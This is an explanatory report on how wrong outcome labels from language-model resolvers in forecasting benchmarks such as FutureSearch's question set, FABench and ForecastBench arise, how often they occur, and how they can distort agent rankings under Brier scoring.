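# Wrong labels from model-resolved questions and their effect on AI agent rankings

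## What a resolver does and what counts as a wrong label

A forecasting benchmark tests how well AI systems predict events. Its makers write questions about the future, collect a probability from each system, and later score those probabilities against what happened. People have usually written the questions and checked the outcomes, but some newer benchmarks use language models for both tasks, and the models sometimes record the wrong outcome. The benchmark then scores every system against that wrong outcome, which may change how the systems rank.

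### One question from start to finish

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 1,499 yes-or-no questions that web-research agents wrote in late September and early October 2025. The paper comes from FutureSearch, a company that builds such agents. One question asked whether the US Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), would add at least five Venezuela-related people or organisations to its blacklist between 15 October and 31 December 2025, under either of two executive orders. Later in October, agents researched each question on the web, and several models used the research to estimate the probability of YES. In January 2026, another panel of agents looked up what had happened and recorded the outcomes. Three of them ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and a fourth,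 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, was used when the three disagreed. The models were then ranked by their average scores over the whole set.

A *resolver* is the model, group of models or person that decides the correct answer to a question, and a *resolution* is the answer the resolver records. A *wrong label* is a resolution that differs from the true answer. An *evaluated agent* is a model, with its tools and prompts, that the benchmark scores and ranks.

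The true answer to the sanctions question appears to be YES. In its Federal Register notice, OFAC (2025) listed seven Venezuelan nationals and four entities on 3 December under one of the two orders. The U.S. Treasury published the evidence at once in *Treasury Targets Money Laundering Network Supporting Venezuelan Terrorist Organization Tren de Aragua*, but a resolver still had to count the names and check which order applied to each. The Gemini agents got the question wrong. Bosse and colleagues explain that a lack of search results about such an event does not show that it never happened.

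What a wrong label does to the scores depends on the scoring rule. The usual one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability an agent gave to YES on question i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is YES and 0 if it is NO. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and an agent that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The rule is strictly proper, meaning an agent gets its best expected score only by reporting its actual probability estimate.

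Suppose two hypothetical agents take a test with two questions. The true answer is YES for the sanctions question and NO for the other, but the resolver records NO for both.

| Agent | Its two forecasts | Score against the true answers | Score against the recorded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 and 0.2 | (0.09 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.065 | (0.49 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.265 |
| B | 0.1 and 0.1 | (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41 | (0.01 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.01 |

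Agent A is much the better forecaster here, and the recorded answers put it last.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) converts the Brier score (BS) to a "Brier Index", 100 × (1 − √BS), on which higher is better and a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 50. The conversion doesn't change the order of the agents, so a wrong label that changes their ranking on one scale also changes it on the other.

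### Why benchmark makers use models

Comparing forecasting agents takes many questions because each question reveals only one outcome, not the probability behind it. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, and one agent always forecasts 70% while another always forecasts 60%. The first agent's expected advantage is only 0.01 Brier points per question. On any single question it either gains 0.07 on its rival or loses 0.13, so it takes roughly 340 independent questions for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error. By comparison, Metaculus's seasonal bot tournament has 300 to 500 questions. Metaculus also runs MiniBench, a fully automated tournament with about 60 questions per two-week round, where it accepts some loss of question quality in return for speed.

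People resolve questions slowly. In a check that Bosse and colleagues commissioned, an expert working carefully with AI help took an average of 13 minutes per question, and up to 55 minutes on the hardest. At the average rate, the full set of 1,499 questions would take about 325 hours, or eight working weeks, not counting any time to check the expert's work. The abstract of *FutureX*, a live benchmark for forecasting agents, cites the difficulty of retrieving timely, accurate answers as one reason no large benchmark of this kind existed before.

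The work never finishes, because question sets become outdated. Once a model's training data extends past the date of an event, the model may have been trained on the outcome. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) add in *ForecastBench* that developers' stated training cutoffs are only estimates, that later rounds of training can introduce newer facts, and that developers have a financial stake in good results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) also notes that a naively built fixed set quickly becomes irrelevant.

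Benchmarks also age when the best models score so close together that the test cannot separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found this to a high degree in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those older than five, though the trend was not statistically significant. Metaculus argues that forecasting avoids this problem because question writers can always ask about narrower or more distant events. That works only if someone keeps writing and resolving new questions.

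So benchmark makers replace old questions with new ones. FutureX issues a new set every week. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), which covers three rounds from September 2026, reports a wait of about two weeks for results. Wang and colleagues built FABench, whose pipeline writes and resolves questions for any past date, so it can produce a new set for each new generation of models.

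Ordinary software can resolve some questions automatically, without a model. ForecastBench uses it to collect outcomes every night from prediction markets, forecasting sites and public datasets. (Until a market question closes, the previous day's crowd forecast stands in for the outcome.) Relying on such sources narrows the choice of questions, and Bosse and colleagues complain that recurring data sources yield questions that are highly correlated or rather trivial. A model with web access can resolve a question about almost anything, but it is most likely to go wrong when the answer is hard to look up.

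### One key for everyone, or a grade for each answer

In the FutureSearch set and in FABench, the resolver settles each question once, and every agent's forecast is scored against the same recorded answer, a *shared key*. The alternative is *per-answer grading*, in which a model reads each agent's output and marks it right or wrong. This is commonly called "LLM-as-a-judge" (*Large Language Models*, 2026). Forecasting benchmarks need it when agents reply in free text. In *FutureSim* (2026), agents may name up to five possible outcomes per question, and the model DeepSeek v3.2 decides whether any of them matches what happened. Comparing exact text would fail there because two differently worded answers can name the same person or event.

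An error in a shared key puts the same wrong y in every agent's sum, but its effect cancels in a comparison between two agents only if they gave the same probability. Changing a recorded YES to NO changes an agent's squared error on that question by 2p − 1, which is +0.4 for agent A's forecast of 0.7 and −0.8 for agent B's forecast of 0.1. If YES was correct, the wrong label therefore raises the error of A, whose forecast was better, and lowers the error of B.

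A grading error, by contrast, affects only the agent whose answer the grader misread. Such errors can also make the ranking wrong, because a grader can be stricter with one agent than with another. An evaluation can have both problems, since a grader that matches free text needs a reference answer, and a wrong reference helps or hurts every agent.

### Three forms of wrong label

The simplest is a flipped answer, a NO where the truth is YES or the reverse. The sanctions question is an example.

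Another kind of wrong label is a missed annulment. *Annulment* means cancelling a question because its stated criteria cannot settle it. The expert who checked FutureSearch's resolutions found a question whose data never appeared because a US government shutdown had halted their collection. Neither YES nor NO is correct for such a question, so a resolver that records either produces a wrong label. This adds random noise to the test, or bias if the resolver tends to choose NO. The opposite mistake, cancelling a question that did have an answer, adds no false answer to the key, but it shrinks the test and can bias it if the cancelled questions are mostly hard ones.

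A third form of wrong label can occur on free-text and numeric questions, when the resolver records the wrong name or figure. For example, it might record a revised economic statistic when the question is about the first release. The size of a numeric mistake matters, and some mistakes are harmless when the question is only whether a figure exceeds a threshold. One FABench question is whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%. A resolver that misreads 0.3% as 0.2% still records the correct NO, but one that misreads 0.7% as 0.6% records NO when the correct answer is YES.

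### How errors spread over the questions

Two resolvers that make the same number of mistakes can do very different amounts of damage, depending on which questions they get wrong. Researchers who train classifiers on imperfect data have names for these patterns of error, and the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cites Frénay and Verleysen for a detailed taxonomy.

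*Random noise*, also called symmetric noise, means the chance of error is the same on every question, as with a resolver that mistypes one answer in twenty at random. *Class-dependent noise* means the chance of error depends on whether the true answer is YES or NO. For example, a resolver that treats a lack of news as a NO will miss many true YES answers but rarely make the opposite mistake. *Question-dependent noise* means the chance of error varies from one question to the next. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is easier to mislabel than a clear one. Similarly, a web-research agent is more likely to mislabel a question if the answer is in a database it cannot search.

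A single error rate doesn't show these differences. Suppose 30% of questions are truly YES, and a resolver errs on 10% of those and on 2% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. A resolver whose errors are purely random could have the same rate. But about two thirds of the first resolver's mistakes turn a YES into a NO, so they favour agents that lean towards NO, whether or not those agents forecast well.

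Question-dependent noise is the closest fit to the failures that Bosse and colleagues describe, and it is also the hardest to handle. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that the two simpler models ignore the properties of individual examples. *Model-agnostic information transfer* allows for them, provided that for every example the chance of error if the truth is YES and the chance of error if it is NO add up to less than one. Otherwise the label carries no usable information about the truth. A resolver that answers NO whenever it finds no news can break this condition. When an event is too obscure for any news, the resolver is certain to be wrong if the event happened and certain to be right if it did not, so the two chances add up to exactly one and the NO is uninformative.

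### Comparing two rankings

One can test whether wrong labels matter by ranking the agents using the recorded answers and again using corrected answers, then measuring how closely the two rankings agree. A *rank correlation* expresses this agreement as a single number, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for a complete reversal.

Four of the forecasters in the FutureSearch test finished in this order: Gemini 3 Pro (Brier score 0.134), GPT-5 (0.149), GPT-5 Mini (0.155) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.165). Suppose, for illustration, that a corrected answer key swapped GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini. Kendall's tau compares the agents in pairs. Of the six pairs, five keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of agents and d is the number of places each agent moves. Two agents move one place each, so the coefficient is 1 −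 12/60 = 0.8.

Swapping the top two agents would also give 0.67 and 0.8, so neither number shows where in the ranking the change happened. Readers of a leaderboard care far more about who is first than about who is third. The two numbers also don't show how far the scores moved. When Akhtar and colleagues changed one setting of their index of benchmark ageing, the new ranking of the 60 benchmarks had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with the old one, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category.

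### What decides whether the ranking survives

The two-question test above was designed so that one wrong label would have a large effect. In a set of 1,499 questions, the same flipped label would change the gap between agents A and B by only 0.0008, compared with the gap of 0.015 between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. So the number of wrong labels matters. The *error rate*, e, is the share of questions whose recorded answer is wrong.

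Rankings also depend on whether the resolver's mistakes resemble an agent's. *Correlated error* is the tendency of a resolver and an agent to be wrong on the same questions in the same way more often than chance would produce. In the FutureSearch test, Gemini 3 Pro did most of the resolving and also came first among the forecasters. This alone doesn't show that correlated error helped it, since a strong model should also do well against correct labels. But an agent that shares the resolver's habit of treating a lack of information as a NO will gain points on the questions the resolver gets wrong that way, and adding more questions will not remove this advantage. The remaining question is how far apart two agents' scores must be, for a given error rate and degree of overlap, before their order is reliable.

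## How models write and resolve questions, and where errors enter

A wrong label can originate when the question is written. If a question names a source that will never publish the needed figure, no resolver can settle it, but a careless one will record an answer anyway. FutureSearch published its agents' prompts along with its results, so readers can examine its system in detail and see where such errors enter.

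### From a news article to a finished question

Bosse and colleagues started from 2,500 "seeds", pieces of text that give a question-writing agent a subject. Of these, 2,000 were news articles and 500 were explanations of revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500. Without seeds, models tended to propose topics that were too broad or too far removed from current events.

An agent with web search read each seed and drafted up to seven rough questions, for a total of 14,073. In earlier trials without web search, models produced questions with false premises, such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when its launch had already moved to 2026. Such a question is too easy, but it does little harm to an answer key because NO is correct and easy to confirm. Other premises can leave a question with no answer. For example, one question in the final set is whether at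 least three states will pay to keep national parks open if the US government shuts down. If there had been no shutdown, neither YES nor NO would have been right unless the criteria covered that case.

Models without web search also wrote questions that relied on sources that did not exist. A resolver can annul such a question or use another source, which the criteria may not allow.

Another agent then rewrote each draft as a full question with background, definitions, dates and a source for the answer. FutureSearch warned this agent against sources that might never appear. Its example was a question about whether global AI investment would pass $150 billion according to a report from Gartner, McKinsey or a similar firm. The firms might publish no such report, leave out that figure or publish too late. An expert who later checked 100 finished questions still found two whose permitted sources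 did not publish the required data.

Some questions are also hard to resolve because the data is published late. Every question had to have an answer by 31 December 2025, but official monthly statistics often come out weeks after the month ends. One question is whether coal's share of US electricity generation in October will be at least 16.00%, according to a monthly report by the Energy Information Administration. If the October figure came out in January, a resolver working in mid-January would find it and have to decide whether it counts despite missing the deadline.

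The choice of threshold also affects how likely a resolver is to make a mistake. FutureSearch told the agent to put numerical thresholds where the outcome was most uncertain, which makes questions harder to forecast and so more useful as a test. But many true values will then lie close to the threshold, where a small misreading flips the answer. Another question is whether battery-electric cars will make up at least 6.5% of new registrations in Italy in November. If the official share is 6.6% but a news article gives 6.4% based on a slightly different count, a resolver that relies on the article will wrongly resolve the question as NO.

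### What the filters let through

Four more agents examined each question. One rated whether it was worth forecasting, another whether its wording was unambiguous, and a third whether an agent would be able to resolve it. FutureSearch kept only questions with the top rating on all three. The fourth agent made a quick forecast to identify questions with an obvious answer. FutureSearch had planned to drop questions with forecasts below 2% or above 98%, but did not because there were so few. After filtering by rating and removing duplicates, it had 1,499 questions, about one in nine of those drafted.

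The resolvability check was the main defence against missing sources. Bosse and colleagues told the checking agent to open the named source and report its current value. If the agent could not open the page, it was to assume that a later agent would also fail. The top rating meant a better than 95% chance of success, so even accurate ratings would let some failures through.

Every question in the final set, including the sanctions question, received that top rating. A check of this kind can reveal that a page won't open, but it is less likely to reveal a recurring reasoning error that the checking agent and the resolver share, such as treating an empty search as a NO. The checking agent also can't foresee every later event. For example, the agents wrote a question that depended on data whose collection was stopped by a government shutdown, although they also wrote questions about the shutdown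 itself.

Outside forecasters rated 149 of the generated questions and rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise unlikely to resolve. Some questions that look flawed will still get a correct answer, because an ambiguity matters only if different readings of the question give different answers for what actually happened.

To remove duplicates, FutureSearch grouped questions with similar text and had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 compare them. Duplicates can repeat errors in the answer key, because a resolver that misjudges an event will probably misjudge it again in another question. Distinct questions can carry the same risk if they depend on the same event. For example, the final set has one question on whether Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket will fly a second orbital mission and another on whether it will launch NASA's ESCAPADE mission, both between 15 October and the end of December. A resolver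 that missed a single launch could get both wrong.

### How the resolver goes wrong

FutureSearch told its resolving agents to read the criteria literally, to look for the named source instead of stopping at a search snippet, and to list every search they ran so that readers could find their mistakes. But according to Bosse and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro, which did most of the resolving, followed instructions poorly.

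**Treating a lack of reports as a NO.** To confirm a NO, a resolver has to establish that something did not happen. This is easy for a prominent event such as an American attack on Greenland, which would be widely reported. For an obscure event, inferring a NO from a lack of reports can fail, as the sanctions question shows. Bosse and colleagues give another hard case, a question about whether the EU or Italy would formalise financing or publish a tender for an East African extension of the Blue-Raman internet cable. Few outlets would report such a tender, so finding no reports is only weak evidence that none was published.

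How little depends on two quantities. Let b be the share of such events that happen, and s the chance that a search finds an event that did happen. If searches never report events that did not happen, then

P(YES | nothing found) = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)]

With b = 30% and s = 95%, an empty search leaves a 2% chance that the answer is YES, and recording NO is reasonable. With s = 40%, the chance is about 20%, so a resolver that records NO will be wrong about one time in five.

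A resolver can make an error by reading a web page after the period a question covers. One question asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 awards from its Safe Streets and Roads for All grant programme on its awards pages between 15 October and 31 December. The resolvers worked on it between 15 and 22 January. Gemini 3 Pro opened the current page, saw a "last updated" date inside the period, and answered without checking further. That date shows the page had not changed since only if the site updates it with every change. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised that it could not verify the answer with one prompt, and with another it found copies of the page from the right period in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Bosse and colleagues say that Gemini had not verified its answer, but they do not say the answer was wrong.

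Resolving a question late is riskier when the number it depends on keeps growing. The set includes a question about whether total pledges to a United Nations climate fund will reach $1.30 billion by 21 November. An agent that looks up the total in January could count pledges made after the deadline and record a false YES.

Gemini 3 Pro tended to trust Google's search snippets without checking whether the question's criteria allowed the source. Reputable sources can differ widely. In its advice to its forecasting agents, FutureSearch notes that Trading Economics puts a figure for Ukrainian debt at 1.84 billion hryvnias and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts it at 7 billion, because they use different definitions. If a question names the IMF and the resolver copies the Trading Economics figure from a snippet, the label can be wrong even though the resolver quoted its source correctly.

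**Failing to reach the data.** Bosse and colleagues found that most agents struggled to use search forms, load data that appears only after a click, and pick specific values out of long PDFs. They saw these problems in nearly every tool they had used, including Claude Code and ChatGPT. The exception was Operator, OpenAI's browser-operating agent. These observations date from January 2026 at the latest, and newer agents may do better. The agents usually found the figures they needed anyway, because most figures appear in more than one place. But an agent that can't open the original source has to rely on someone else's account of it, and the agents sometimes misread those accounts.

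The resolver annulled too few of FutureSearch's questions. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none, and Claude Opus 4.5 annulled five, or 0.3% of the set. Based on the expert's check, about 4% should have been annulled. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its main bot tournament in spring 2026, about 9%, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*. Part of the gap between Metaculus and FutureSearch may be because FutureSearch's questions were better.

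Bosse and colleagues blame Gemini's tendency to accept snippets, but the system's design probably contributed too. The published prompt offers only YES and NO as answers. It mentions annulment only in the instruction to defend the answer and list possible weaknesses. Opus received only the questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed, so if all three gave the same answer to a question that should have been annulled, the system could not annul it.

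### Designs with less room for error

Many of these failures occur because an agent has to search for the evidence and then interpret it. ForecastBench's database questions avoid both steps. Karger and colleagues generate them by filling fixed templates with data from sources such as ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests, and FRED, a collection of economic statistics. For example, a question might be whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. A language model helps sort the questions by topic and remove poor ones, but software reads the outcomes from the data. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of ForecastBench scores, reports that these questions make up 250 of the 500 in each round.

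The remaining risks are that the data are wrong or that the software reads the wrong entry. A programming mistake that makes it read the wrong entry could affect every question built from the same template. ForecastBench also resolves these questions to the latest available value, so a revision to the data can flip an answer after the benchmark has scored the forecasts. The new answer is correct under the benchmark's rules, but an agent's score may change even though its forecasts have not.

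In the original design, half of each 1,000-question set consisted of pairs of ordinary questions. Models gave a probability for each of the four possible combinations: both events happen, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. If the label for one event is wrong, the answer key marks the true combination false and a false one true, so two of the four recorded answers are wrong. Pairing also raises the error rate. If each ordinary question independently has a 2% chance of a wrong label, a pair has about a 4% chance (1 − 0.98²) of containing at least one.

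FABench still uses a language model but gives it less to decide. For scheduled events such as company earnings and official statistics, Wang and colleagues had an agent choose upcoming releases from published calendars, and a template turned each into a question. Fixed rules set the thresholds: the latest first-published value for a statistic, the current interest rate for a central bank, and the predecessor's opening weekend for a film. For questions that agents wrote, the answer comes from the named official source's first release, so later revisions do not change it. The record includes a link, a quotation and the reasoning, and numerical results were read twice.

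Question writers can also state in the criteria when a question should be cancelled. A question on whether the Seattle Seahawks will beat the New England Patriots in the opening game of the 2026 American football season resolves to NO on a tie and stays unresolved if the game is postponed and not completed that day. A resolver that follows this rule needs no special judgement to cancel the question. Of the 292 questions that agents wrote for the first release, Wang and colleagues discarded 31 and left 7 unresolved, so 254 remained.

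A separate agent, from the same model family as the writers and without web search, reviewed the wording of these questions and whether they were still open on the forecast date. It could catch a vague definition but, unlike FutureSearch's checking agent, couldn't open the named source to see whether the figure was there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some questions were written with the outcomes visible. A writer that can see the outcome is less likely to name a source that never reports it, but may choose events because of how they turned out. Wang and colleagues give no error rate for the finished key, so the advantage of their design is plausible but unmeasured.

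FABench takes another 33 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, along with the market's own resolutions, which can also be wrong. FutureSearch, in *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, calls disputes over resolutions on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi "endemic". A resolution that is correct under the market's rules may also be wrong for a similar question with different rules. Wang and colleagues matched 21 of their agent-written questions to Polymarket contracts on the same events, and only 2 pairs had identical rules. The other 19 pairs differed in the source used to settle the question or in how they treated a postponement.

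Another approach is to generate questions from news articles that already report the outcome. Wang and colleagues describe two question sets made this way, the Daily Oracle benchmark and OpenForesight. The model doesn't have to search for the outcome or decide what a lack of reports means, although the article may be mistaken or the model may misread it. The question can also give away the answer. Before editing, over 40% of the questions selected for OpenForesight contained the text of the answer. Such sets probably also underrepresent events that quietly failed to happen, since newspapers seldom report them.

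MiniBench, Metaculus's two-week tournament, appears to be closer to ForecastBench's database questions than to FutureSearch's system. In *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting* (December 2025), Metaculus said that it created and resolved the questions automatically from public data, including FRED, Google Trends and share prices, and that it planned to add questions written by language models later. The following May, Metaculus (2026) described question creation and resolution as "fully automated" and expected slightly noisier results for that reason. It did not say in either announcement that a language model resolves the questions, so the most likely resolver is ordinary software that reads published data, at least for the questions described in December. Nor did it explain who or what resolves any model-written questions added since then.

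### Which faults favour one answer

A fault can add random noise to the answer key or bias it towards YES or NO, depending mostly on what the resolver does when evidence is missing or out of date.

| Fault | Likely effect on the recorded answer |
|---|---|
| The search finds nothing about an obscure event | False NO |
| The agent reads a running total after the deadline | False YES |
| The source never publishes the figure | Missed annulment, probably a NO if the agent finds nothing else |
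| The agent misreads a number in a long document | Either answer, roughly at random |
| The agent uses a source with a different definition | Either answer, but possibly the same one each time |

The last two faults look alike on a single question but can have different effects across a whole set. A misread digit is as likely to be too high as too low, while a source with a broader definition gives a higher figure every time. If many questions ask whether a number will exceed a threshold, using that source will produce false YES answers and very few false NOs.

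The share of labels that false NOs make wrong also depends on how many events really happen. Suppose a resolver misses 10% of true YES answers and makes no other mistakes. If 30% of the true answers are YES, close to the 29% that FutureSearch's resolver recorded, 3% of the labels will be wrong. If 62% are YES, the share recorded in FABench, 6.2% of the labels will be wrong. FABench's named sources should make such misses less common, but a resolver that seems accurate enough on one set of questions may not be on another.

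False NOs are easy to overlook in a question set like FutureSearch's. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announces a plan, the answer to whether it will act within three months is almost always NO. A resolver that records NO after a brief search will therefore be right on most of these questions, and its mistakes will be on the few where the institution did act in time.

False NOs would also make forecasters look worse calibrated than they are. The five forecasters in the FutureSearch test gave YES an average probability of between 37% and 42%, well above the recorded 29%, and Bosse and colleagues concluded that all of them leaned towards YES. If 3% of all the labels were false NOs, the true share of YES answers would be about 32%, and the lean would be smaller but still present. The expert's check found only two flipped answers, one in each direction, which is too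 few to show how common false NOs are.

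## How often model-made resolutions are wrong

The most direct measurement comes from FutureSearch's own question set. Bosse and colleagues drew 100 of the 1,499 questions at random, and their expert spent about 22 hours resolving them again. The expert found four errors. One question resolved as yes should have been no, one resolved as no should have been yes, and two should have been annulled.

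### What four errors in 100 can show

Four errors in 100 is 4%, but Bosse and colleagues report an error rate of 4.9%. The difference comes from their uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the check. If the expert finds k errors among n questions, the updated probabilities for the error rate e follow a Beta distribution:

e ~ Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1)

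With k wrong answers in a sample of n, the posterior mean error rate is (k + 1)/(n + 2), here 5/102 = 4.9%. In effect, the prior adds one imaginary wrong answer and one imaginary right answer to the sample. The middle 95% of the distribution runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, so the full set could contain about 24 to 147 wrong labels.

Halving the width of this interval would take about four times as many questions. If the expert had checked 400 questions and found 16 errors, the interval would be 2.5% to 6.4%. Checking the extra 300 questions would have taken another 65 hours.

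The rate for each kind of error is even less certain. Two flipped answers in 100 give an interval of about 0.6% to 7.0%, and two missed annulments give the same interval, so the check can't show which kind is more common. It also measures only one panel of agents on one mix of questions, so the 4.9% figure may not apply to another benchmark, even one with the same resolver.

### Cancelled questions and wrong answers

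Bosse and colleagues compare their system with Metaculus, where people write most of the questions and about 8% have been annulled. Their expert thought 3 of the 100 questions should be annulled. With the same prior, that gives an estimated annulment rate of 3.9%, with an interval of 1.1% to 8.4%. The interval just includes Metaculus's 8%, so the comparison suggests, but doesn't establish, that the automated questions needed annulment less often.

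An annulment rate measures how many questions are broken, while an error rate measures how many recorded answers are wrong. Let a be the share of questions that should be annulled, m the share of those that the resolver answers anyway, and f the share of the remaining questions on which it gives the wrong answer. Then

e = a × m + (1 − a) × f

In the expert's sample, 3% of questions were broken (a), the resolver missed two thirds of those (m), and it mislabeled 2 in 97 of the rest (f), which matches the overall error rate of 4%. A platform that annuls 8% of its questions and catches every broken one has no errors from missed annulments. If 8% of the questions given to FutureSearch's resolver had been broken and it had still missed two thirds of them, missed annulments alone would have made 5.3% of its labels wrong.

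Outside forecasters also judged 149 of the questions without this kind of full check. They could accept a question, reject it softly as resolvable but trivial or uninteresting, or reject it outright as ambiguous or flawed. The paper reports 122 acceptances (75.2%), 25 soft rejections (16.8%) and 12 outright rejections (8.1%). These add up to 159, so the 122 is probably a misprint for 112, which fits both the percentage and the total. The ratings don't measure how often resolutions were wrong, because a trivial question is usually easy to resolve and a resolver can still get a badly worded one right.

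*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audited MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, and flagged problems in 40 of its 55 question types. It suggested keeping questions that have no possible answer, labeling them "N/A", and rewarding models that decline to answer them. This would not work for a forecasting benchmark that asks only for the probability of YES, so its makers have to cancel unanswerable questions.

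Prediction markets provide the nearest human baseline for wrong answers. Polymarket settles its markets through UMA, where someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. The answer stands unless somebody disputes it, and a dispute can go to a vote among holders of UMA's token. UMA reports that 98% of proposals go undisputed and that most disputes are about proposals made too early. Disputes about the content of the answer affect about 0.4% of proposals. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that the human answers are 98.2% accurate. These figures may overstate the human proposers' accuracy, because a wrong answer that nobody challenges becomes the official one.

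### Other audits of model resolvers

An earlier estimate is close to FutureSearch's. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) generated thousands of questions from news articles and resolved them with a search model from Perplexity. They estimated that the model was wrong less than 5% of the time, but they measured this on questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, where people had already recorded an answer. In about half of the cases where the model disagreed with the recorded answer, contradictory information online left the right answer unclear even to the researchers.

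They generated most of their questions by having a model change the details of existing ones, to avoid testing only events that had made the news. For example, a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China became one about a Ford upgrade in the United States. Nobody may have written about the Ford upgrade, so a search model could find that question harder to resolve than one from Metaculus. These variants had no earlier answer to compare with, and the search model's answer became the label.

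Paleka and colleagues discarded questions that the search model could not resolve, along with those where its answer contradicted the source article. This removed 2,095 of 4,762 questions, or 44%. It probably lowered the error rate among the rest, but the under-5% figure does not measure by how much. Because some labels might be wrong, they scored forecasts with the Brier score instead of the logarithmic score. If a question is wrongly labeled NO, a 99% forecast receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the forecast approaches 100%.

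The labels in FutureX, the weekly benchmark, have only been partially checked. *LEAP* (2026), a paper on combining probability estimates, started with 160 FutureX questions and kept 157 after excluding "manually verified label conflicts". If all three excluded questions had wrong labels, the error rate would be 1.9%. This is better read as a minimum, because removing conflicts that someone has noticed is less thorough than resolving every question again. Any errors that remain also affect other studies that use the released answers, such as *ForeDreamer* (2026), which scored its system against them on 208 FutureX questions.

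Companies and researchers who want models to settle prediction markets have run larger tests. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* tests GPT-4o on Polymarket markets with at least $100,000 in trading. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025) gives results for a bot that proposes answers alongside human proposers. Kota's *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) has three models vote on questions from the US exchange Kalshi. Wen, Zhou and Huang's *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) uses only Polymarket markets with disputed outcomes.

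| Study | Resolver | Questions | Share of answers that differed from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosse and colleagues | Panel of Gemini 3 Pro agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 for disagreements | 100 drawn at random | 4% |
| Paleka and colleagues | Perplexity search model | Metaculus and Manifold questions | Under 5% |
| Chainlink | GPT-4o with web search | 1,660 Polymarket markets | 10.7% |
| UMA | UMA's bot | Polymarket markets | About 22%, or 5% without early or ambiguous cases |
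| Kota | Three models, votes weighted by confidence | 1,189 Kalshi questions | 16.6% |
| Wen and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.1, the best of five models | 259 disputed Polymarket markets | 10.4% |

The prediction-market figures are mostly two to four times as high as FutureSearch's, partly because the tests differed in several ways. Kota's models could not search for themselves. They all received the same sources, up to ten from a single search, none published more than a day after the market's resolution date. FutureSearch's agents could follow links and look for the official source, and they worked at least two weeks after the last deadline. The market tests also used older or smaller models. A resolver built on the best models of late 2026 might do better than any in the table, but none of these audits tested one.

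Accuracy also varies by subject. GPT-4o matched the official outcome on 99.7% of sports markets in Chainlink's test but only 84.3% of political ones. It had trouble with questions that required counting or ordering events over time, such as whether Elon Musk had posted about Dogecoin more than three times in March. Kota's voting system was right on 92.9% of sports questions, 79.4% of political ones and 58.0% of those about companies. Always answering NO would have been right on 59% of Kota's full set. FutureSearch's questions are mostly about policy, economics, diplomacy and courts, where the market tests found more errors than in sports.

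The UMA bot's error rate depends heavily on which cases an evaluator counts. Many of its mistakes were answers given before the event had finished, which a benchmark can avoid by waiting. But the lower of UMA's two rates also excludes ambiguous cases, so it applies to a benchmark only if the resolver recognises such cases and sets them aside, which Gemini 3 Pro rarely did.

### What FutureSearch removed later

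FutureSearch later reused its questions for Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), a benchmark in which agents "forecast" past events using only web pages saved at the time. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), who describe the benchmark in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, removed 82 of the 1,499 questions (5.5%), leaving 1,417.

That is close to the estimated error rate of 4.9%, but the two numbers measure different things. Liptay and colleagues removed questions with ambiguous criteria, a risk of incorrect resolution, or an outcome that people could have known before the question was asked. They also cite mismatches between the dates when they wrote the questions, saved the web pages and resolved the outcomes. They don't say how many questions they removed for each reason. Questions removed because of a risk of incorrect resolution may still have been resolved correctly,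 and those whose answers were already known may have been easy to resolve.

Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score was 0.134 on the original set and 0.138 on the reduced one. If the remaining labels stayed the same, its average on the removed questions must have been about 0.06, much better than on the rest. So the filter can't have removed mainly wrong labels that contradicted Gemini's forecasts, because that would have improved Gemini's score. Most of the removed questions may have been easy, or some may have had wrong labels that agreed with Gemini's forecasts, since the same model did most of the resolving.

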